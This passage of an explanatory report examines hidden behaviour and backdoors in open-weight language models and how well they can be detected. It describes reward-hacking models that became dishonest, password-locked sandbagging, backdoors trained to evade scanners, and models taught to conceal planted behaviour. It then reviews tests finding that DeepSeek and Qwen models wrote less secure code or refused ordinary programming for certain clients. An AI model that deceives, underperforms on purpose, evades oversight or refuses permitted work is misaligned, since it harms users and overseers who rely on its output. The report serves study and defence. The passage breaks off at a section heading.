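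Reinforcement learning can also produce hidden behaviour without anyone intending it. Labs train models on huge numbers of automatically graded tasks, and a model can earn a good grade by cheating. In a study that CyberScoop reported in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research taught a model to cheat on coding exercises, and the model became dishonest in other tasks too.

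Bad behaviour learned in one setting does not always spread to others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* also describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers trained in August 2026 on the worst graded tasks they could find. It cheated readily on anything that looked like a graded test, but otherwise behaved as well as the normal version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt presented the request as a graded task.

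This containment strengthens the innocent explanation in one respect, because behaviour that depends on context can look like a backdoor even when nobody planted it. The behaviour of Anthropic's cheating model came to depend on grading, although nobody had chosen grading as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest something similar could happen when a lab distils several specialized models into one. If one of the specialists has a bad habit, the new model may learn to associate the habit with that specialist's subject. They cite DeepSeek and Moonshot among the labs that combine models this way.

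A very narrow trigger would still be hard to explain as an accident, but a broad one could also be deliberate. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, the researchers built the poisoned data on purpose, yet an instruction that only resembled the original produced about 60 to 70% as many bad answers as the original did.

### Why a laboratory backdoor is not evidence about a released one

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves and knew how to trigger it. Many used Alibaba's Qwen, which suits this work because it is free, capable and available in small sizes. A headline about a backdoor in Qwen may therefore refer to a copy that researchers altered. The experiments would have produced the same results whether or not Alibaba had hidden anything in the version it publishes, so they are not evidence that it has.

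To prevent this confusion, Matsuoka sorts evidence into controlled demonstrations such as *Sleeper Agents*, odd behaviour in released models, and confirmed attacks in the real world. Even if several demonstrations together cover every step of an attack, they do not amount to an incident, because each may depend on conditions that the others lack. Matsuoka looked for a public case in which dormant behaviour, a trigger and an agent's access combined to cause large-scale damage, and had found none by 5 August 2026.

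The experiments show that the threat cannot be dismissed on the grounds that planting hidden behaviour is too difficult. They do not establish how well it would work in the largest open models, some of which have more than a trillion parameters. To find out whether a lab has actually done it, testers would have to examine the weights the lab released without knowing what the trigger might be.

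## How well hidden behaviour can be found

A tester who has a model's weights can run the model on any input and examine every step of the calculation. But the weights do not include a list of triggers for hidden behaviour, and nobody can try every possible input. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), notes that vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows 32,000^5, or about 3 × 10^22, five-token phrases. Trying them all at a million phrases a second would take about a billion years.

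Testers therefore have to sample inputs, or look for traces that planting a backdoor leaves in the model.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a company runs 10,000 prompts through a model and finds nothing wrong. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of seeing no bad answer in 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

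(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

The company can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the kind it tested. At that rate, a product handling a million requests a day could still produce 300 bad answers daily.

The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. If the trigger is the name of a government agency and none of the 10,000 prompts contains it, the company has learned nothing about how the model behaves when the name appears. Running a million prompts of the same kind would lower the bound to 3 in a million but would still miss the trigger.

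### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no practical test will detect. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

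Their definition compares two ways of training. Honest training produces a classifier h. Backdoor training produces a classifier h′ and a secret key, which lets its holder alter any input slightly so that h′ gives the opposite answer. A tester is any procedure D that examines a classifier and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every tester that runs in a feasible time,

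|Pr[D(h′) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≈ 0

"Feasible" means that a test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The difference between the rates at which such a test flags backdoored and clean classifiers must shrink faster than the inverse of any polynomial. A feasible test that flagged 90% of backdoored classifiers would therefore flag about 90% of clean ones too. Kim explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that this rules out future methods as well as current ones.

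The proof distinguishes black-box testers, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, from white-box testers, who also have the weights. The black-box result holds for any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a small component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the output. Otherwise, the classifier works as usual.

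A tester without the key cannot forge a signature, so the tester cannot find any input on which the two versions differ, even by reading the component itself. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, the component is not disguised, so a tester with the weights might notice it and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but would still be unable to activate the backdoor.

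The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. One version applies to a network with a single hidden layer, where the trainer draws that layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer draws these weights from a slightly different distribution, with a regularity that depends on the secret key. Adding the key to an input then flips the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Even a tester with all the weights and training data therefore cannot detect this backdoor. A second version, for another simple type of network, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

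The white-box proof does not cover large language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. It is also unknown whether the white-box backdoors would survive further training. The signature-based backdoors can survive it, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that ordinary training leaves it unchanged. However, a customer would probably become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect.

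In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a cryptographic check into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, by setting its weights directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who can only label poisoned training examples cannot get the same protection. The attacked model has to learn the rule for recognizing the trigger from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it. A rule too hard to learn from examples cannot be planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

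This gives a lab an advantage over an outsider who poisons its data, because the lab can change the weights directly. A backdoor with a secret key would also suit a government that wanted to keep rivals from using the backdoor, as with Dual_EC_DRBG. But Kaneko's result helps mainly after an attack, when investigators have examples of the trigger, and does not help a tester who has never seen an example.

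The white-box proof also makes published data and code less reassuring, because the dishonest trainer in that proof uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. To rule out this kind of attack, a developer that publishes its data and code, as the makers of Apertus do, would also have to show that it had not tampered with its random numbers.

### Probes on internal activity

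When a language model processes a prompt, it calculates millions of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Matsuoka reports that probes detected when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to switch to bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random prompt that activated the backdoor and a random one that did not, the probe would rate the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the researchers trained them on generic contrasting examples unrelated to the trigger.

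*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, reports a similar result for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features detected the trigger without controlling the response, but removing certain others suppressed the language switch.

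The researchers knew the trigger in each case. Without it, a company's probe would have nothing to detect. Probes are more useful for monitoring a running system, where an attacker eventually has to use the trigger. But if a coding agent calls its model 50,000 times a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 50 false alarms a day.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Researchers test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Outsiders who audit an open-weight model have the weights but usually not the training data, so their access falls between that of the fourth team and that of the other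 three.

Later exercises were harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, one team secretly trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify them. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty.

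Other researchers have tested automatic tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for open-weight models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained about 800 backdoored models and measured how well several methods recovered the triggers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, from November 2026, describes a forensic tool that sorts models into "backdoored", "suspicious" and "clean".

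| Test | Detection | False alarms | Did the auditor know the type of behaviour? | Clean reference model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 weakened models | 3 of 3 normal models | Yes | Yes, a weaker one |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of runs with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not measured, since every model had a planted behaviour | No | No |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Only when scoring the results | No |
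| Hughes and colleagues | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | Varied widely; in one model, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger | Yes | No |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 4 of 5 models labelled "backdoored" | None of 17 clean models labelled "backdoored", but all 17 "suspicious" | Partly, as it looked for suspicious commands | Optional |

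The testers in the British exercise did worse than they would have done, on average, by tossing a coin for each model. The opposing team had trained the weakened models to imitate a less capable model, so their wrong answers looked natural. It had also given the normal models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, and these set off the probes.

In a second phase, the testers could train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every weakened model. It also improved some normal models, so the testers still classified only two of the five correctly.

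That result is more encouraging for a company than the score suggests, because a company can remove a weakness without proving it was there. But the training has to cover the task on which the model is holding back. When the researchers trained a model on tests where it was not holding back, its performance on the others did not recover. A firm worried that a model writes careless code for government clients would presumably need to train it on code for those clients. The researchers also caution that weaknesses controlled by a password may be easier to remove than other kinds.

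The agent in *AuditBench* was allowed ten guesses per run, which makes the 58% result less impressive. Many of the behaviours also appeared in ordinary conversation, so they should be easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, and a stronger one might do better. Many of the models initially revealed their planted behaviours when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, and anyone planting a real backdoor could do the same.

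Access to the models' internals helped less than one might expect. The best tools generated many varied prompts and studied the models' responses. How the researchers had planted the behaviour mattered more than the choice of tool. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it gave much smaller gains on models trained on examples of it, which is the method a lab planting a backdoor would probably use.

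### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues use a side effect of poisoning. Their backdoored models memorized the examples that had planted the backdoor more strongly than the rest of their training data. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, including the trigger.
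2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks them by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change what it would normally write.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

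A detection rate of 88% with no false alarms is a good result for a method that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the reasoning used in the 10,000-prompt example, zero false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading Chinese releases. Earlier tools also performed worse in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues than their developers had reported, and this one could likewise do worse when others test it.

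The researchers say that the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but this is true only of its first three steps. In the last step, they used a different test for each kind of backdoor. They checked whether the answers had become alike when the backdoor produced a fixed reply, and counted security flaws when it produced insecure code. A user who did not think to check for insecure code could overlook the right candidate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and is not a "silver bullet".

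The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed piece of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The scanner might recover a trigger such as an agency's exact name in a licence header. It would probably miss a trigger as broad as "work for a foreign government", though testers could look for that one by changing cues in their prompts.

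### Whether a tester has to know what to look for

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because models have many harmless habits that resemble backdoors. For example, a model given the words "Respond Spanish:" will answer in Spanish, and a tool that searches for any unusual response to a phrase would flag this too. The Microsoft results suggest that the claim is too strong for fixed triggers, but false alarms are a real problem.

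Hughes and colleagues encountered this problem even though they assumed that the tester knew which behaviour to look for. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour. The researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so the test shows only whether a tester would recognize a trigger that was already among the candidates. Even then, other tokens sometimes ranked higher because they worked as jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training without any backdoor. Methods that built up a trigger step by step, using the model's internal calculations as a guide, found jailbreaks but never the trigger.

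Some backdoors were easier to find because related phrases also triggered them. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a tester would not have needed the exact name. Other backdoors had no trigger phrase. One model became hostile whenever a conversation was about Elon Musk, and a tester would have needed to suspect that he was the target to check for this. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify triggers based on meaning by working backwards from a known bad action. They succeeded with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

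### Reading the weights

Some kinds of tampering are easy to see when a model can be compared with a clean copy. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes a backdoor that took less than six minutes to add to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and changed roughly 5,600 of its weights (about 0.0002%). On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. But when the researchers compared the two models' weights, the largest change stood out by 226 standard deviations.

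The comparison cannot show whether a change is malicious. In another test, the maximum score was 14.6 for a model with a poisoned fine-tune and 14.1 for one with a harmless fine-tune. A company could use the comparison to check a re-upload presented as identical to the lab's release, but not to tell whether a model that someone has openly fine-tuned is malicious.

Weight comparison needs a clean reference, and the lab's own release has none. The lab may also publish an earlier version from before the final training, but a company that distrusts the lab cannot assume that version is clean. Weight comparison therefore does not work against a backdoor that the original developer planted, which is the most worrying case for state influence.

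Without a reference, the forensic tool looks for rare tokens that make a model write commands, such as an instruction to download a file. It recovered the planted commands from four of five backdoored models. But it did not classify any of the 17 clean models as clean, so a company that rejected every suspicious model would reject all the clean ones too. The researchers refined the tool on some of these models, so it may do worse on new ones.

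The study includes a small check of Microsoft's approach, using a similar memory test. A poisoned model gave the planted reply in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger. A model whose weights the researchers had edited directly gave neither. The check covered only one model of each kind, but it makes sense that a scanner that looks for memorized examples would have trouble when there were few or none to memorize.

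*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoors without running the suspect model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without being told that there was a backdoor. Khilar then trained models to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it could. The method found neither of two such backdoors, although both still worked every time. In each model the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network, and a better version of the method might use that trace.

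A lab could apply Khilar's method to every published scanner and release its model only once it passed them all, though a later scanner might still detect the hidden behaviour.

### Scanning a whole model hub

Suppose a hub scans all two million of its models, and 1 in 10,000 has a backdoor. The scanner detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models, which is probably better than any current tool would manage across so many kinds of model.

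| | Number of models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 200 | 190 |
| Clean | 1,999,800 | about 20,000 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged models would have a backdoor. A second scanner with the same error rates would cut the list to about 180 backdoored models and 200 clean ones, few enough for people to examine by hand. These figures hold only if the two scanners' errors are unrelated. If harmless fine-tuning causes false alarms in both, many more clean models will stay on the list.

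How much a clean scan should reassure a company choosing a single model depends on whether the lab would have trained any backdoor to evade the scanner. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor. If the scanner would miss 12% of such backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its main test, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. If the lab would have trained any backdoor to evade that scanner, the chance stays at about 1%.

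## Tests of whether Chinese models write less secure code for some users

Finding an unknown trigger is hard, but testing a suspected one is fairly simple, because testers only have to vary the cue and compare the code. Two American companies have published such tests of Chinese models. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike mainly tested cues that are politically sensitive in China (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The defence contractor Booz Allen tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. Both found differences, but neither published enough data for outsiders to tell how large the differences really are.

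### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It used the raw model instead of DeepSeek's app or API, so that no filter on the online service could affect the results. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten categories, such as database access and cryptography. They varied only the system prompt, the background instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions also specified who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

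Counting the basic one, the researchers used 121 versions. They ran every task five times with each version, which gives

121 versions × 50 tasks × 5 repeats = 30,250 prompts per model

An AI judge rated each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person rated 85 of the responses on the same scale. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

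With no cue, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system (the kind of computer that runs a factory or power plant) based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the rise of 8.2 percentage points is 43% of the original rate. The company reports statistically significant effects from several cues, including less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It stresses that these are average differences over many answers and that a cue does not make every answer insecure.

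In one example, the researchers asked R1 for PHP code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure program when the prompt contained no cue. When the request was for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and wrote invalid PHP. Its response still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

In a follow-up, the researchers combined several cues in a request for a Uyghur community website. R1 built a working site but left out any real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read the users' data. Every repetition produced a site with severe flaws, and 35% of the sites protected passwords badly or not at all. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws. CrowdStrike does not give the number of repetitions or any flaw rates for the football sites, so the comparison is mainly illustrative.

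R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled such requests. Before refusing, R1 wrote out reasoning that included a detailed plan for the program, then answered with a one-line apology. The researchers used no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's weights. A political restriction in a downloaded model can therefore interfere with ordinary programming. Users can see a refusal and switch to another model, but they may never notice insecure code. The evidence that R1 writes less secure code for some users is weaker than the evidence for refusals.

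### What the Tibet figure can support

CrowdStrike does not report how many responses lie behind each percentage. If each comes from a single version of the prompt, it rests on 50 × 5 = 250 responses. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap between two such percentages varies by chance, is then

√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375

or 3.75 percentage points. The gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. In a study with only one comparison, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which meets the usual 5% standard for significance.

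However, the study allowed 120 comparisons with the basic prompt. At the 5% standard, about six of them would look significant even if no cue had any effect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for this, would require a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, or 13 points, and the Tibet gap is well below that. If all 121 versions had a true rate of 19%, the highest observed rate would still be about 25% by chance.

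These calculations are rough because they treat the 250 responses as independent. Each of the 50 tasks appears five times, which makes the real uncertainty larger, but both percentages come from the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could make it smaller.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave a vulnerability rate for only one scenario. He assumed that the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan clients were lower.

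The Washington Post had published a few more figures two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that R1's code for industrial control systems was typically flawed in 22.8% of cases. If both sets of figures come from the same test, the industrial setting accounts for 3.8 points of the 8.2-point increase. Tibet accounts for the other 4.4 points, little more than one standard error.

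The same account gives a higher rate, 42.1%, for industrial control systems run by the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of requests from that group, which may have left only about 100 responses to score. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the 19.3-point gap, which is more than three standard errors. A cue can evidently change how secure R1's code is. But nearly every government treats the Islamic State as an enemy, so this result is not evidence of influence by Beijing in particular.

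CrowdStrike may well be right that several cues had significant effects, because it probably had far more data on each place or group than on any single prompt. Its list has 12 settings, such as a healthcare provider or no setting at all, nine options for the place or group, including none, and 13 named organizations. If CrowdStrike paired every setting with every place or group and tested the organizations separately, that would make 12 × 9 + 13 = 121 prompts. Each place or group would then have appeared in 12 prompts and 3,000 responses. The standard error would fall to about one point, and an average rise of four points for Tibet would be convincing. CrowdStrike could settle the question by publishing the average for each place or group.

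The judge also adds uncertainty, because it was 91% accurate and so got about eight of the 85 test cases wrong. If it errs equally often on secure and insecure code, the true rates would be about 12% without the cue and 22% with it, because many of the reported flaws would be false alarms. Random errors like these make a real difference look smaller. The judge could also create a difference where none exists if its errors depend on the cue, for example if it grades code more harshly when a web page is named after a Uyghur group. The 85 checks, spread over 121 versions of the prompt, are too few to detect that.

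### An unsuccessful attempt to repeat the result

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post, describes four attempts to reproduce the finding. The author worked with a colleague, Aditya Singh, in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent cues with a control.

The first test used 20 tasks, each run five times, and an AI judge with a five-point scale. The second replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection. The third used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test created by Meta and CrowdStrike that scores code with static analysis (software that looks for known kinds of flaw). None of these three showed a noticeable difference. The fourth measured programming ability instead of security, and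 R1 solved the problems normally when given the cues. On one set of problems, it began to refuse only when the prompt linked the client to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

These tests were too small to rule out an effect. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 responses per cue would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and one with 282 about 64% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 410. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither researcher has a security background.

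In one of these tests, R1's code was vulnerable 85% of the time without any cue, which left little room for a cue to make it worse. A reader who checked the responses agreed that the code was insecure and that the judge was not simply too strict. CrowdStrike measured 19% for the same model, probably because its tasks and scoring were different. Western tools can also have high rates. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that at least 73% of the code from seven older Western tools was vulnerable on 81 prompts written to probe common weaknesses, though this is a poor basis for ranking R1.

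 Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and only the differences within a study say much about cues.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In May 2026, Booz Allen tested Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the American comparison. The models had to write a new program in four of the eight tasks, add a feature to an existing program in three, and find ten planted flaws in one. Two of the tasks closely resemble CrowdStrike's PayPal and website examples. The 27 versions of the system prompt also follow CrowdStrike's pattern, with clients ranging from a US federal agency to a local restaurant.

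The main result compares code written for a neutral user with code written for a US government agency. The company also measured how often each model refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives the refusal rate for each model.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score with the US agency cue | Average refusal rate on the sensitive tasks |
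|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen (2026) said in a press release that three of the four Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code" for the US government, but "significantly" overstates DeepSeek's figure of 5%. The report also states that Chinese models wrote less secure code in general, but according to Help Net Security, Kimi had the best overall security score of the five models tested, ahead of Claude.

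The appendix reports 3,389 runs, of which Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That is an average of about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each combination of model and cue. The company repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it does not give the number of runs or a margin of error for any percentage.

Suppose programs average one flaw each, flaws occur independently, and testers collect 15 programs with the cue and 15 without it. A rise of 130% would then be about 2.8 standard errors, so Qwen's result could be real even in a small sample. A rise of 20% or a fall of 18% would be about half a standard error, and detecting a 20% rise reliably would take around 430 programs of each kind. Unless Booz Allen had much more data than 15 programs of each kind, its figures for MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude are compatible with no change.

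Booz Allen attributes the unscored runs to refusals. That seems inconsistent with its own chart, which shows that the five models refused only about 35% of the time on average, even on tasks designed to provoke refusals. Some runs, such as those that asked a model to review code, may have produced nothing to score.

The account of the refusals is also inconsistent. The researchers paired tasks about China with similar ones about Russia, such as detecting Chinese or Russian hackers. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates from 8% to 80%. The published list has 11 tasks about China and nine about Russia, so a model that behaved as described would refuse 55% of them. That fits Qwen's 54%, but not MiniMax's 80% or DeepSeek's 8%.

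Some prompts changed more than the client. In one set, the neutral prompt told the model only that it was a senior software engineer. The American prompt described a defence contractor whose code had to meet military security standards and whose engineers took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". A model that follows instructions should write safer code for the American prompt, whatever it has learned about the United States. It is unclear which kind of prompt produced the figures in the main chart. The example beside the chart is a short prompt that only names a government agency, but the chart's title refers to a "persona", the term for the longer prompts. If the longer prompts were used, they could explain Claude's improvement and would make Qwen's decline more surprising.

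Accounts also differ on how the researchers ran the models. Booz Allen's report lists both cloud services and locally hosted copies, but a company representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online rather than downloading them. This affects what the results mean for open weights, because an online service can add hidden instructions or filters. Heim told Fox News that models used online may be more prone to bias. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers to political questions about China while a copy hosted by Amazon did not, so the host can affect a model's answers.

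An example in the appendix has the same problem. In its reasoning on a military task, MiniMax cited a rule against helping with warfare, which it attributed to "my instructions". It wrote the code anyway, with six references to software packages that do not exist. Booz Allen treats the rule as part of the model's training, but if the test ran online, the rule could have come from the service.

Booz Allen and CrowdStrike both have a commercial interest in the subject. Booz Allen works for the US government and sells AI evaluation services. It used its report to promote its testing tools and to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them on the same page as its findings. The results may still be correct, but these interests are a good reason to ask for the data.

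### Whether anyone intended it

Neither company claims to have found sabotage. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the differences and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write insecure code. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and concedes that it cannot prove intent. However, it calls the flaws "highly obfuscated" and warns that ordinary tools cannot catch "this level of tradecraft". This wording implies that somebody designed the flaws, but careless programmers also write code that looks correct and contains a flaw.

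Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the researchers did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the DeepSeek findings highlight threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". The Republican congressman Darin LaHood, whom Uren quotes, said the findings showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against American security.

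The Chinese government has a motive to break into the websites of Tibetan and Uyghur groups, but several details do not fit sabotage well. A saboteur would want the target to use the code, yet R1 refused nearly half of Falun Gong's requests, and its code for the Tibetan bank was invalid. The worst results were for the Islamic State, whose factories are not an obvious priority for Beijing. Tom's Hardware reports that R1's most secure code was for American clients. Booz Allen found the opposite for Qwen, so the two studies do not confirm each other on Washington's main worry, that Chinese models write less secure code for Americans.

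Qwen's result is harder to dismiss because the cue names a plausible target and the reported change is large. But the flaws Booz Allen looked for, such as hard-coded passwords, would help any attacker, not only the Chinese government.

### Side effects, unusual prompts and chance

CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught R1 to associate words such as "Falun Gong" with bad things, and that these associations made its behaviour worse in general. This would be a form of emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that the effect can depend on context. DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned on a mixture that included insecure code, seemed normal in standard tests but gave harmful answers when its system prompt was about coding. But as in Betley's experiment, the training data was insecure code, not political material.

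Heim suspects a similar side effect in Booz Allen's findings. He told Fox News that the study seemed credible, but that the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice". His explanation fits CrowdStrike's cues better than Booz Allen's. China's content rules require labs to train their models to avoid supporting separatism, but give them no reason to teach hostility towards an American agency that wants an admin console. All four labs are subject to those rules, yet their models' results range from no change to a 130% increase. The two models that refused most often showed the largest increases, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

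Olejnik thinks the wording of the prompts may explain the results. He accepts that many kinds of prompt change a model's output, but told Fox News that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to verify its causal claims or extend them to Chinese models as a class. The company replied that adding specific context is "a best practice" in security testing. That is a reason to add context, but it is not evidence that the content of the cue mattered more than the presence of extra words.

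Other research supports Olejnik's concern. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from programming requests and concluded that phrasing affects how secure an open model's code is. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) ran a similar test with typos and paraphrases on models including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and a member of the Qwen3-Coder family. If a typo can introduce a vulnerability, a phrase about a federal agency might do so for reasons unrelated to politics.

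The quality of the training data could matter too. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post suggested that models have seen more good programming material from the United States than from Tibet. If so, a model might write worse code for any obscure place.

Booz Allen included cues that could test these possibilities, such as a restaurant, a personal blog and a hobby photographer. If Qwen's score also rose for the restaurant, the mention of the US government would explain little of the result. The company's published findings do not include results for these controls.

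Chance is the simplest explanation for differences between groups, and *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading chance can be. The researchers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ran 30.7 million programs written by seven American and French models. The prompts gave the model an identity, using 112 countries, 234 occupations and 20 gender labels. The researchers then shuffled the identity labels within each task 1,000 times to estimate how much the groups would differ if identity had no effect.

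Before this check, country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 combinations of model and test. Afterwards, the median ratio of the real differences to the shuffled ones was 1.00, so country typically mattered no more than a random label. It had looked important because each country had fewer programs than each gender or occupation, and small groups vary more. Occupation had a real but tiny effect on how the models wrote code. Eren and colleagues measured correctness and style, not security, and tested no Chinese models. But CrowdStrike could run the same check on its own data by shuffling the cues within each task and counting how often a gap as large as Tibet's appears.

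### The missing comparison with American models

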